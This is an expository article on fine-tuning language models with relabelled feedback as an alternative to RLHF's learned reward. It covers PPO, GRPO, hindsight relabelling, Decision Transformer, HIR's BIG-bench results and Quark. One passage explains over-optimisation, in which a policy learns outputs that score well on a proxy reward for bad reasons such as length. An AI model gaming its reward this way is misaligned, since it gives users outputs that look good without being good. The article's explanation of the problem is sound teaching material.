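# Fine-tuning language models on relabelled feedback instead of a learned reward

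## How reinforcement learning from human feedback works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its outputs. It suits tasks such as writing a helpful reply or a faithful summary, where people can recognise a good output but can't write a formula for one. Researchers used it in 2017 to teach software agents to play Atari games from people's choices between short clips of play, and began applying it to language models in 2019. It became widely known in late 2022, when OpenAI named it as the method behind ChatGPT. In RLHF, a separate network learns to predict people's judgements as a single number, the reward, and the language model then learns to produce outputs that score highly. A family of simpler methods uses the judgements without this reward.

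### The language model as a policy

A language model takes a piece of text, the prompt, and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). A program draws a token, appends it to the text and repeats the step until the output is complete. The probability of a whole output $y$ for a prompt $x$ is therefore a product over its tokens:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

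In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in a given situation. Here the situation is the prompt, the action is the output, and the policy is the language model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that this is much simpler than the classical setting of a robot or a game, because the output does not determine the next prompt and one reward usually covers the entire output.

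Training normally starts with supervised fine-tuning, which needs no reward at all. Someone writes a good answer to a prompt, say "Why does bread rise?", and the training program adjusts the model so that this answer becomes more probable. It does so by reducing the cross-entropy loss:

$$L = -\sum_{t} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A token the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.69 to the loss, and one it gave a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6, so the least likely tokens in the written answer have the most influence on training. The loss usually includes only the answer's tokens. The prompt's tokens influence the predictions, but the model isn't trained to produce them.

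*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) set the pattern that most later work copied or simplified. The OpenAI team hired about 40 contractors as labellers and fine-tuned GPT-3, at the time the company's main language model, on human-written demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. They then trained the resulting model with RLHF to produce InstructGPT. The demonstrations alone helped a good deal, but plain supervised fine-tuning needs a person to write every good output and can't learn from bad ones.

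### What a judge can report

Judging an output is often easier than writing one. The judge may be a person, a program or another model, and the feedback can take several forms. Suppose the fine-tuned model gives these two answers to the bread question:

- Answer A: "Yeast ferments sugars in the dough, and the gluten traps the carbon dioxide it gives off."
- Answer B: "The heat of the oven makes the flour swell."

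A correctness check passes A and fails B. A rating might give A a 6 and B a 2 on a seven-point scale. A comparison records only that A is better than B. Written criticism of B could read, "Dough rises before it goes into the oven. Explain what the yeast does." Only the criticism would help a writer fix the answer.

Classic RLHF uses comparisons, which are noisy. Ouyang and colleagues report that their labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), which presents a test bed that simulates human judges with language models, reports 66% agreement among real human annotators. Any method that learns from such data has to treat a single verdict as evidence about quality and allow for conflicting verdicts.

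### From comparisons to a reward model

The Bradley–Terry formula, an old statistical model of paired contests, does this by giving every output a hidden strength $p > 0$ and setting the probability that a judge prefers A to B at $p_A / (p_A + p_B)$. Writing each strength as $p = e^{r}$, with a score $r$ that can be any real number, turns the formula into

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

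Equal scores mean a coin toss. A lead of one point means that about 73% of verdicts should favour A.

The reward model is a network that supplies these scores. Ouyang and colleagues took the supervised model, removed the last layer, which produces token probabilities, and had the network return one number $r(x, y)$ for a prompt and an output. Their training loss for a pair with preferred output $y_w$ and rejected output $y_l$ was

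$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

For the bread question, an untrained reward model might give A and B the same score, giving a loss of 0.69. If training moves A to 1.5 and B to 0.5 (invented numbers), the loss falls to 0.31. Adding the same constant to both scores would not change the loss, because the formula uses only the difference between them. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted all the scores after training so that the human-written demonstrations had an average score of zero.

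"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" collected more comparisons from each labeller by asking for a ranking of four to nine outputs per prompt, on about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine outputs yields 36 pairs. Because pairs from the same ranking are closely related, the reward model overfitted within a single pass when all the pairs were shuffled into one dataset. Processing all the pairs from a prompt together prevented this.

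In a cross-validation test, the reward models predicted the choices of labellers from their training groups 72.4% of the time and those of labellers outside those groups 69.6% of the time. This is close to the rate at which the labellers agreed with each other, so the models perhaps could not have learned much more from single verdicts. The formula also limits what the reward model can express. Because it puts all outputs for a prompt on one scale, it cannot represent people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Lambert regards it as an approximation that often works well, which seems fair.

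### Optimising against the reward

From here on the human judges are no longer needed. The last stage of InstructGPT used about 31,000 prompts without any labels: the policy generated an output for each, the reward model scored it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy. The objective was, in its basic form,

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x, y) \,\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \,\big]$$

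The left-hand term is the average reward of the policy's own outputs, and the right-hand term is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x) / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over outputs drawn from the policy, where the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they differ more. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily it is penalized.

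The penalty is there because the reward model is only a proxy. It was trained on outputs much like those of the reference policy, and its scores may mean little for outputs that are very different. Without the penalty, the policy tends to find outputs that score well for bad reasons, such as great length. This failure is called over-optimisation. The final version of InstructGPT also had a term in its objective to maintain the probability the model assigned to ordinary pretraining text, because the reinforcement learning stage had lowered its results on several public benchmarks.

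This pipeline trains the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which relies on the advantage, the amount by which an output did better than expected. The bread question can illustrate this with $\beta = 0.2$ and each answer treated as a single step, although PPO works token by token. If the policy produces answer A, and now gives it three times the probability that the reference policy does, a penalty of $0.2 \times \log 3 \approx 0.22$ reduces the reward from 1.5 to 1.28. If the expected result for this prompt was 1.0, the advantage is +0.28 and the update makes A more probable. Answer B has the same probability as under the reference policy, so it incurs no penalty. Its reward of 0.5 gives an advantage of −0.5, and the update makes it less probable.

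Like supervised fine-tuning, the basic update follows the gradient of an output's log-probability, but the model generates the output instead of a human writer, and the update multiplies the gradient by the advantage. The advantage can be negative, so the update can make a bad output less likely. PPO also guards against large changes to the policy. It divides the output's probability under the updated policy by its probability under the policy that generated it. Once this ratio has moved past a set margin in the intended direction, such as 20%, the output contributes no further change.

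All this takes four networks, each of them a language model or a modified one:

| Network | What it does | Starting point in InstructGPT | Changes during PPO? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Generates the outputs; the model that people will use | Supervised model | Yes |
| Reference policy | Gives the probabilities for the KL penalty | Supervised model | No |
| Reward model | Scores each complete output | Supervised model, then trained on rankings | No |
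| Value network | Predicts, at each token, the result still to come, so that PPO can compute advantages | Reward model | Yes |

The results established the method's reputation. Labellers preferred the outputs of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the equally large GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and they also preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the larger GPT-3. Part of this gain came from the demonstrations rather than the reward, but the supervised model, trained only on the demonstrations, ranked below the models that were trained further with PPO.

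### Fewer parts, but still one number

A long-standing complaint about this pipeline is that it has so many parts. The reward model must be ready before the main training can begin, the policy must keep generating text while it trains, and errors in one network feed into the others. Lambert calls RLHF far more costly than plain instruction tuning, and notes that good practice for reward models is still unsettled. But he also reports that many papers after ChatGPT offered supervised approximations, and that the field repeatedly found RLHF and its relatives hard to replace, which is a reason for caution about any method that promises to do the same job by supervised training. Some of RLHF's relatives are simpler than RLHF itself. Direct preference optimisation, for example, fits the policy to comparisons without a separate reward model.

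Reinforcement learning has meanwhile shed some of the parts itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has no value network. As the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes, that network is typically as large as the policy, so the saving is considerable. GRPO has the policy generate a group of outputs for the same prompt and measures each against the others:

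$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If one output in a group of four earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the successful one gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure gets about −0.58. Every token of an output receives the same advantage. Some later versions don't divide by the standard deviation, because dividing by it gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all the outputs succeed or nearly all fail.

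The reward model can also be dropped when a program can check the answer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a mathematics answer earns 1 if it matches the known solution and a piece of code earns 1 if it passes its tests; otherwise the reward is 0. This became the standard way to train reasoning models after DeepSeek published the recipe for its R1 model in 2025. In the September 2026 version of his book, Lambert adds that reasoning recipes often switch off the KL penalty, which removes the need for the reference policy and leaves only one network and a checker. However, a program of this kind cannot check whether a reply is helpful or a summary is faithful, and the last stage of R1's training still used preference reward models for general requests.

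The other complaint, which applies to both the old pipeline and the new one, is that a single number discards most of what the judge knew. When a labeller ranks answer A above answer B, the reward model never receives the labeller's reasons. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) describes the reward as an information bottleneck and illustrates it with feedback from a programming environment. The error message identifies a division by zero on line 73 and includes the input that caused it. The reward for the same attempt is 0, as it would be for a program that failed for a different reason. With GRPO, the model learns nothing from a prompt if every output in the group fails, because the rewards are all equal and every advantage is zero, even though each failure may have come with an explanation.

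Better reward models would not fully solve this, because turning a judgement into a score loses information, however accurate the score is. The alternative is to label each output by adding the feedback it received to the prompt, and then to train the model with ordinary supervised fine-tuning to produce the output given that prompt. When the model is used, the prompt includes the label for a good output. In the simplest version that Dubois and colleagues tested, this label is one token meaning "preferred".

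## Hindsight relabelling and its first use on language models

Hindsight relabelling, which labels an attempt with what it turned out to achieve, comes from robotics. A robot arm that pushes a box to the wrong place has still shown how to push a box to that place. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) turned this observation into a training method. Over the next few years, other researchers found that imitating relabelled attempts could replace reinforcement learning altogether. In February 2023, a group at UC Berkeley applied the idea to a language model.

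### A missed target as a success

In one task from Andrychowicz and colleagues, a simulated arm has to push a box to a target on a table. The reward for each step is 0 if the box is close to the target and −1 otherwise. An untrained arm almost never gets the box there, so nearly every attempt gets the same total, which gives the learning algorithm no signal about which pushes were better. (GRPO stalls in the same way when every output in a group fails.) The team also tried rewards based on distance to the target, but none of them solved any of its tasks. In some runs the arm learned not to touch the box, apparently because moving it the wrong way was penalised.

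Hindsight experience replay stores each attempt at least twice. If the target is at the left edge of the table and the box stops near the middle, one copy keeps the original target, with a reward of −1 at every step. The other copy uses the place where the box stopped as the target, and a program recomputes the rewards, so the last step has a reward of 0. The policy's input includes the target and the positions of the arm and the box. The policy can learn from the second copy how to get a box to the place where it stopped, and after many attempts that end in different places, it can generalise to targets that no attempt has reached.

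Relabelling requires an easy way to work out which goal an attempt achieved. For the box, that goal is its final position. The goal must also not affect the physics. The same push moves the box the same way whatever the target is, so the record of the push is still valid after the target changes. The learning algorithm has to be off-policy, meaning that it can learn from actions the current policy would not have chosen.

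A toy problem from the same paper shows how large the effect can be. The state is a row of bits, each action flips one of them, and the goal is a particular pattern. With 40 bits there are about a trillion patterns, so an agent that flips bits at random will practically never hit the right one. A standard algorithm solved the problem for rows of up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 bits with it.

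The three robot tasks were pushing a box, sliding a puck to a target beyond the arm's reach, and picking a box up and moving it to a point in the air. The standard algorithm solved none of them without relabelling, but solved all three almost perfectly with it. The best replacement goals were places that the object reached later in the same attempt, and places from anywhere in the training history worked less well. Relabelling helped even when the team cared about only one target, although training on many targets was faster. On a physical robot, the pick-and-place policy succeeded in two of five trials at first, and in all five after the team retrained it with noise in its observations.

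### Imitation in place of reinforcement learning

Hindsight experience replay improves the data but still needs a reward function to rescore each attempt, a value network, and an algorithm that uses both to train the policy. Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019) used none of these in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, which traces relabelling back to work by Kaelbling in 1993. If an attempt is a perfect demonstration of how to reach the place where it ended, the policy can imitate it, as a language model imitates a written answer in supervised fine-tuning.

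Their method, goal-conditioned supervised learning, repeats a cycle in which the policy tries to reach some goals, a program relabels each attempt with the state it actually reached, and supervised training makes the actions in the attempt more probable given that state. Any state along the way can serve as the goal for the steps before it, so one attempt of 50 steps yields 1,225 training examples. The policy only has to be at the goal when time runs out, so a roundabout route is as good a demonstration as a direct one. For this definition of success, Ghosh and colleagues proved that the supervised objective, minus a correction, is a lower bound on the probability of reaching the intended goals. The correction grows with the length of the attempts and with the difference between the new policy and the one that collected the data.

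The label can also be an amount of reward. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed giving rewards to the policy as commands, such as a request for a lot of reward within a certain time, instead of predicting them. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, built a working version and illustrated it with a tiny environment. From the starting state, action 2 earns one point and ends the episode. Action 1 earns two points but leads to a state where the only move loses one point. The policy should therefore choose action 2 when asked for one point in one step, and action 1 when asked for one point in two steps. The policy can learn from every attempt, because even one that earned little is a valid example of how to earn that amount.

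When using the trained model, the operator asks for a high return, which is the total reward over an episode. To make this work in practice, Srivastava and colleagues kept only the best attempts in memory and, during training, asked for returns at or slightly above the average of the best ones so far. They acknowledge that their method does not formally maximise the expected return.

In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) brought the idea close to language modelling by training a GPT-style network on sequences in which each step has three tokens: the return (the total reward still to come), the state and the action. To use the network, they set the first token to a high return and subtracted each reward from it as the agent earned it. In one small demonstration, a network trained only on random walks through a graph produced shortest paths when the first token was set to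 the highest possible return.

On simulated locomotion tasks where an expert scores 100, Decision Transformer averaged 74.7. A strong reinforcement learning method averaged 63.9, and imitating the same data without return labels averaged 46.4. But Chen and colleagues also tried imitating only the best attempts, which often worked about as well as Decision Transformer. On one walking task, imitating the best quarter of the data scored 80.9, compared with 74.0 for Decision Transformer. The right fraction to keep varied from task to task, and finding it took test runs in the environment. Training on all the data with return labels avoids that search, but these results show no clear advantage in quality when good data is plentiful.

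All these methods have the same structure, which Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021), in *RvS*, wrote as a single objective:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \sum_{\tau} \sum_{t} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, \omega)$$

Here $\tau$ runs over the recorded attempts and $t$ over the steps of each attempt, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and $\omega$ is an outcome that followed. If $\omega$ is a later state, this is goal-conditioned supervised learning. If $\omega$ is a return, it is upside-down reinforcement learning or Decision Transformer. *DT-JEPA* (2026) describes a generalised Decision Transformer from 2022, which also allows other statistics of the attempt and treats the whole approach as "hindsight information matching". A policy trained this way is an outcome-conditioned policy, which gives the probability of each action given the state and the desired outcome.

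Emmons and colleagues found that a plain two-layer network could match the more elaborate Transformer models, but that these methods were comparatively weak when the training data came from random behaviour. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (2022) reports that upside-down reinforcement learning can fail to settle on a good policy where luck affects the outcome. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the central limitation is the difficulty of stitching together the good parts of different attempts.

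### Instructions as goals

Hindsight relabelling can also be used when the goal is a written instruction. *HIGhER* (Cideron and Seurin, 2019) trained an agent to follow such instructions in BabyAI, a simulated grid world. When the agent failed, a second network, trained on the agent's earlier successes, wrote a new instruction to match what the agent had done. Robotics still uses this kind of relabelling. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relabels a robot's attempt with an instruction that matches what the robot accomplished, so the attempt can provide a training signal even if it made no progress on the original command.

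These systems take text instructions but output movements. In *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) used relabelling to train a model that also outputs text. The abstract presents their method, Hindsight Instruction Relabeling (HIR), as opening up a "family of reward-free approaches" that learn from relabelled instructions. The paper appeared online on 10 February 2023 and at the ICML conference that July. Its claim to be the first use of hindsight relabelling on language models needs some qualification, because a different group had posted a method for fine-tuning language models on "hindsight feedback" four days before the paper appeared online.

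HIR carries the vocabulary of goal-reaching over to text as follows:

| | Pushing a box | HIR |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Target position | Instruction in the prompt |
| State | Positions of the arm and the box | The question and the text so far |
| Action | Movement of the gripper | The next token |
| Effect of an action | The box moves | The token joins the text |
| Relabelled goal | Where the box ended up | An instruction that the output fulfils |

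A language model is already a policy, so it can be given the instruction as its goal without modification. Zhang and colleagues also describe it as its own "world model", since each token it produces becomes part of its next input.

Training alternates between collecting outputs and learning from them:

1. The model answers a batch of training questions, each preceded by a fixed initial instruction. It samples at temperature 1, which means that it draws tokens with exactly the probabilities it assigns to them. Repeated tries at a question can therefore produce different answers.
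2. A feedback function $R$ judges each output, and a relabelling function $\phi$ uses the verdict to choose an instruction that fits the output.
3. Supervised training makes each output more probable given its question and its new instruction. The updated model then generates the next batch.

Either function could be a trained network, but in the experiments both were a few lines of code. There were two possible instructions, "Generate a correct answer to this problem" and "Generate a wrong answer to this problem". With $p$ for the instruction, $q$ for the question and $o$ for the output, the appendix defines the functions as

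$$R(o, p, q) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } o \text{ is correct and } p \text{ asks for a correct answer} \\ 1 & \text{if } o \text{ is wrong and } p \text{ asks for a wrong answer} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$$\phi(o, p, q, r) = \begin{cases} p & \text{if } r = 1 \\ \neg p & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $r$ is the value of $R$ and $\neg p$ is the opposite instruction. So $R$ measures whether the model did what the instruction asked, and a wrong answer earns a 1 if a wrong answer was the request. The combined effect is simpler than the formulas look. Whatever the original instruction was, every right answer ends up with the "correct" instruction and every wrong answer with the "wrong" one.

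### One question through the loop

BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests for language models, includes small logic puzzles. One of them is about three golfers. Eve finished above Amy, Eli finished below Amy, and the model must choose whether (A) Amy, (B) Eli or (C) Eve finished last. The right answer is (B).

Training starts with the instruction to generate a correct answer. Suppose the model samples (A) on one try and (B) on another. The feedback function compares each with the known solution, and the relabelling function produces two training examples:

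| Sampled answer | Value of $R$ | Instruction in the training example | Text to imitate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A) | 0 | "Generate a wrong answer to this problem" | (A) |
| (B) | 1 | "Generate a correct answer to this problem" | (B) |

Both examples are now accurate. Filtered fine-tuning would keep the second and discard the first, whereas HIR trains on both. After training, the prompt always includes an instruction to answer correctly.

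The analogy with the robot is looser than the shared name suggests. When a box stops ten centimetres from the target, the policy learns about reaching a nearby position, and the network can apply much of what it learned to the target. There are countless possible positions, and each attempt records exactly which one the box reached. HIR's test had only two goals, and the "wrong" goal covers every possible mistake. Nobody will ask the finished model for a wrong answer, so any benefit from training on failed outputs has to come indirectly, through better responses to the instruction to answer correctly.

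In HIR, the counterpart to the robot's intermediate positions is sub-output relabelling. The training program cuts an output at a random token, moves the part before the cut into the input, and trains the model to produce the rest. The feedback and relabelling functions evaluate only the part after the cut. If a judge could assess individual sentences or paragraphs, the good first half of a long answer could get a different instruction from the bad second half. But the scripted check in the experiments covered only the final answer, so every cut of an output would presumably have received the same instruction. Many of the answers were also just a letter in brackets, so there was little to cut.

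### Three additions to the loss

HIR's training objective has more in it than the cross-entropy loss of ordinary supervised fine-tuning:

$$L = L_{\text{supervised}} + \alpha L_{\text{contrastive}} + \beta L_{\text{entropy}}$$

with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.001$ in the experiments.

The contrastive term is meant to stop the model from ignoring the instruction and giving the same output whatever it says. For a batch of $n$ examples it is

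$$L_{\text{contrastive}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{P(o_i \mid q_i, p_i)}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} P(o_i \mid q_k, p_k)}$$

The fraction is the probability of an output given its own question and instruction, divided by the sum of its probabilities given each question-and-instruction pair in the batch. If the batch holds only the two golfer examples, and the model gives answer (B) a probability of 0.6 when the prompt asks for a correct answer and 0.2 when it asks for a wrong one, the fraction is 0.75 and the loss for (B) is 0.29. If the instruction had no effect on the model's output, the two probabilities would be equal, the fraction would be 0.5 and the loss would be 0.69. In a real batch, however, most of the other pairs also contain a different question, so the model can lower the loss by distinguishing the questions. This weakens the training signal for distinguishing the instructions.

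The entropy term rewards the model for keeping its probabilities spread out. HIR learns only from answers that the model samples, so if the model puts nearly all its probability on one answer to a question too early, it stops producing the alternatives and can't learn from them, even if one is correct. Many reinforcement learning algorithms include an entropy term for the same reason.

The last addition, label smoothing, also keeps the model from becoming certain. It appears only in the list of settings, not in the formula for the objective. Ordinary cross-entropy training pushes the probability of each token in the training text towards 1. With the smoothing factor of 0.2 used here, the target for that token is roughly 0.8, and the remaining 0.2 is shared equally among all the tokens in the vocabulary.

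Zhang and colleagues removed three components one at a time and measured the percentage of correct answers on three tasks. The last row gives the model before any training:

| Version | Geometric shapes | Tracking three objects | Logical deduction, three objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full HIR | 90.3 | 100.0 | 91.7 |
| Without sub-output relabelling | 86.1 | 100.0 | 75.0 |
| Without the entropy term | 47.2 | 100.0 | 48.3 |
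| Without label smoothing | 84.7 | 100.0 | 23.3 |
| Untrained model | 9.7 | 29.3 | 33.3 |

The tracking task was easy enough that no ablation made a difference. On three-object logical deduction, removing label smoothing cut the score from 91.7 to 23.3, below both the untrained model and the 33.3 expected from guessing among three options. Removing the entropy term nearly halved the score on two of the tasks. The paper concludes that each component helps to some extent, but the results seem to support a stronger conclusion, that relabelling plus plain supervised training was fragile and needed safeguards against overconfidence to work at all on some tasks. The ablations don't test the contrastive term, so its contribution remains unknown.

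### The test on twelve reasoning tasks

The main experiment used FLAN-T5-large, a Google model with fewer than a billion parameters, on 12 BIG-bench tasks. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate copy for each task on 80% of its questions and tested it on the rest. They compared HIR with three other ways of training the same model. PPO used a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Filtered fine-tuning, which the paper calls Final-Answer RL, sampled answers as HIR does but trained only on the correct ones. Supervised fine-tuning used the correct answer to every training question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, and its last row is the plain average of the rows above.

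| Task | Untrained | PPO | Filtered fine-tuning | HIR | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking three objects | 29.3 | 35.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Tracking five objects | 15.6 | 15.6 | 15.6 | 61.2 | 17.0 |
| Tracking seven objects | 6.6 | 6.3 | 10.0 | 42.6 | 13.4 |
| Logical deduction, three objects | 33.3 | 57.0 | 86.7 | 91.7 | 90.0 |
| Logical deduction, five objects | 44.0 | 44.0 | 54.0 | 67.0 | 61.0 |
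| Logical deduction, seven objects | 49.3 | 43.0 | 60.0 | 62.0 | 64.0 |
| Date understanding | 35.1 | 90.5 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 96.0 |
| Object counting | 31.0 | 33.0 | 56.7 | 65.0 | 70.0 |
| Geometric shapes | 9.7 | 11.0 | 66.7 | 90.3 | 90.0 |
| Penguins in a table | 46.7 | 50.0 | 56.0 | 53.0 | 53.0 |
| Coloured objects | 20.0 | 30.0 | 77.0 | 77.8 | 90.0 |
| Word sorting | 1.1 | 1.1 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 24.7 |
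| Average | 26.8 | 34.7 | 56.2 | 67.7 | 64.1 |

HIR's average is 33.0 points higher than PPO's and 11.5 points higher than filtered fine-tuning's. The paper gives HIR's lead over PPO and filtered fine-tuning as "11.2% and 32.6% respectively", but it appears to have swapped the two margins.

The large gap between HIR and PPO is weak evidence for HIR, because PPO barely learned. On five of the twelve tasks PPO finished no higher than the untrained model, and most of its average gain came from date understanding alone. Zhang and colleagues tuned PPO by trying 16 combinations of learning rate and KL coefficient on one task, then used the best combination for all twelve. But the learning rate they chose was the lowest of the four they tried, so a lower one might have done better. Their PPO settings also allowed only two layers of the network to change, a restriction that HIR's settings don't list.

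Filtered fine-tuning is a fairer baseline. It used the same code and settings as HIR, and the only stated difference was that it discarded the wrong answers. HIR won on nine tasks, tied on two and lost on one, which supports the claim that failed outputs are worth keeping. More than half of its total lead comes from two tasks, tracking five objects and tracking seven. In these, players each hold a ball and make a series of swaps, and the model has to work out who has which ball at the end. Over the other ten tasks, the lead falls to about 6 points. The settings may also have suited HIR better, since the paper describes no separate tuning for the filtered version.

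The comparison with supervised fine-tuning depends on the same two tasks. HIR leads by 3.6 points overall but trails by about 3 without them. Supervised fine-tuning scored below chance on both tasks (20% with five options, about 14% with seven), although it was given the right answer to every training question. HIR was trained only on whether its own guesses were right, and it is hard to see how relabelling alone could overcome that disadvantage. Differences in training, such as the smoothing and entropy terms or the number of passes over the data, seem at least as likely an explanation, but the appendix doesn't list the supervised fine-tuning settings needed to check this.

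In word sorting, the untrained model sorted only about 1% of the lists correctly, so HIR had hardly any examples to pair with the "correct" instruction. Relabelling turns failures into valid training examples, but on a task like this it doesn't supply the missing correct answers. HIR reached only 3.4%, while supervised fine-tuning, which could imitate the correct answers directly, reached 24.7%.

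A second experiment repeated the training with the smaller FLAN-T5-base. HIR raised its average from 16.7 to 59.6, a slightly larger gain than the large model's 40.9 points. On the task of tracking seven objects, the small model scored 68.3, well above the large model's 42.6, so chance probably affects the scores for single tasks considerably. The paper reports only one score for each task and doesn't show how much it would vary between runs.

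Even if the numbers are accurate, the experiment tested a problem quite different from the one RLHF addresses. A script judged the outputs using an answer key. No person rated or compared any output and there was no reward model, so the experiment did not compare HIR with the full RLHF pipeline. Every label was also correct, whereas human judges often disagree. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in the published version that the feedback was binary and based on answer correctness. For human feedback, they suggest that a reward model could score the outputs and that the relabelled instruction could then read "give me an answer that ranks about 75% in training data". They did not test this, and it would require the reward model that HIR was meant to avoid.

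## Ratings and comparisons written into the prompt

HIR's labels carried one bit of information, and Zhang and colleagues suggested graded labels but did not test them. Other researchers were already using them. Starting in 2022, several groups trained language models on labels that recorded the rank of a score, a set of separate ratings, or a comparison between two outputs. A finer label keeps more of the judgement, but most of these methods still need a trained scoring model to produce it.

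### A good or bad token

The coarsest label is a single token that means "good" or "bad". Dubois and colleagues tested it in fine-tuning under the name binary reward conditioning. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) used it in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. The goal was to let the model learn from offensive or badly written text without imitating it later.

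Earlier work put a control token at the start of a whole document. Korbak and colleagues found that labelling each sentence, or each line of code, worked much better. For example, if a forum page has nine polite sentences and one insult, sentence labels mark only the insult as bad, while a single label marks the whole page as good or bad.

Programs did all the judging. A classifier estimated how toxic each sentence was, a detector counted personal details such as email addresses, and a style checker counted violations of PEP8, the style guide for Python. If a segment's score reached a threshold, the "good" token went in front of it, and otherwise the "bad" token did. With $c_i$ for the label and $s_i$ for the sentence or line that follows it, the training loss for a document was

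$$L = -\sum_i \big[\log \pi(c_i \mid c_{<i}, s_{<i}) + \log \pi(s_i \mid c_{\le i}, s_{<i})\big]$$

Both the labels and the text count towards this loss, whereas HIR trained only on the output. The model therefore also learns to predict the next sentence's label, so it could write "bad" into its own output and continue with text to match. To use the model, Korbak and colleagues started each text with "good". In the toxicity and personal-information tests, they also blocked both label tokens by setting their probabilities to zero, according to Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024). For code they blocked only "bad", so the model could write a new "good" before every line.

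The models used the smallest GPT-2 architecture (124 million parameters) and trained on 3.3 billion tokens. Across 4,096 generated samples, the average toxicity score was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after pretraining with labels. Performance on standard benchmarks was about the same, and the models trained with labels were still less toxic when an automated search looked for prompts that provoke toxic text. But the same classifier supplied the labels and graded the samples, so the scores would not reflect any kind of toxicity it misses.

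The timing of the labels also mattered. Models that had ordinary pretraining and were then fine-tuned on 330 million or 1.6 billion labelled tokens remained considerably more toxic than models trained on labels from the start. Korbak and colleagues conclude that learning good behaviour from the outset is more effective than learning bad behaviour and then trying to unlearn it. This is discouraging for the use of labels in fine-tuning, although the result comes from very small models.

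In fine-tuning, the two new tokens also start without any meaning and acquire it only through training. Korbak and colleagues set each one's initial embedding (the vector that represents it inside the network) to the average of all the others plus a little noise. HIR's plain-English instructions may have an advantage here, because a model that follows instructions can already make some use of the word "correct".

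### Reward quantiles

With a single threshold, an output that barely passes gets the same label as the best output in the dataset. *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) instead sorts outputs by reward and divides them into equal-sized groups, called quantiles, each with its own token. With five quantiles, token 5 marks the best fifth of the outputs and token 1 the worst fifth. The reward comes from an existing scorer, which for toxicity was the Perspective API, a Google service that rates comments.

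Training repeats three steps:

1. The model writes continuations of the training prompts. In the first round it does so without a label, and in later rounds token 5 comes before each prompt.
2. The scorer rates the new outputs, which join all the earlier ones in a pool. A program sorts the whole pool again and gives every output the token of its current quantile.
3. Supervised training makes each output more probable given its prompt and its token. The examples come equally often from every quantile.

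Re-sorting the pool raises the standard as training goes on. In an invented example, an output scores 0.90, where 1 is harmless, and gets token 5 because the top fifth of the pool starts at 0.85. If the top fifth starts at 0.97 a few rounds later, the same output drops to token 4 or lower. Token 5 now stands for better text than before, so a model that follows it will produce better samples for the next round. HIR's loop doesn't have this effect, because a correct answer keeps its label permanently.

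Quark also retains the KL penalty. With $c_k$ for the token of quantile $k$ and $\mathcal{D}^k$ for the outputs in that quantile, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{k}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}^k}\Big[\log \pi(y \mid x, c_k) - \beta \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}, c_k)\big)\Big]$$

The first term covers only the tokens of the output. The second compares the new model's next-token probabilities with the reference policy's at every position, so training still needs the reference policy. This penalty runs in the opposite direction to the one in RLHF. It averages over the reference policy's probabilities, so it is largest when the new model gives very low probability to tokens that were likely under the reference policy. Lu and colleagues suggest that computing the penalty exactly at each step, instead of subtracting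 an estimate from the reward, may make training easier.

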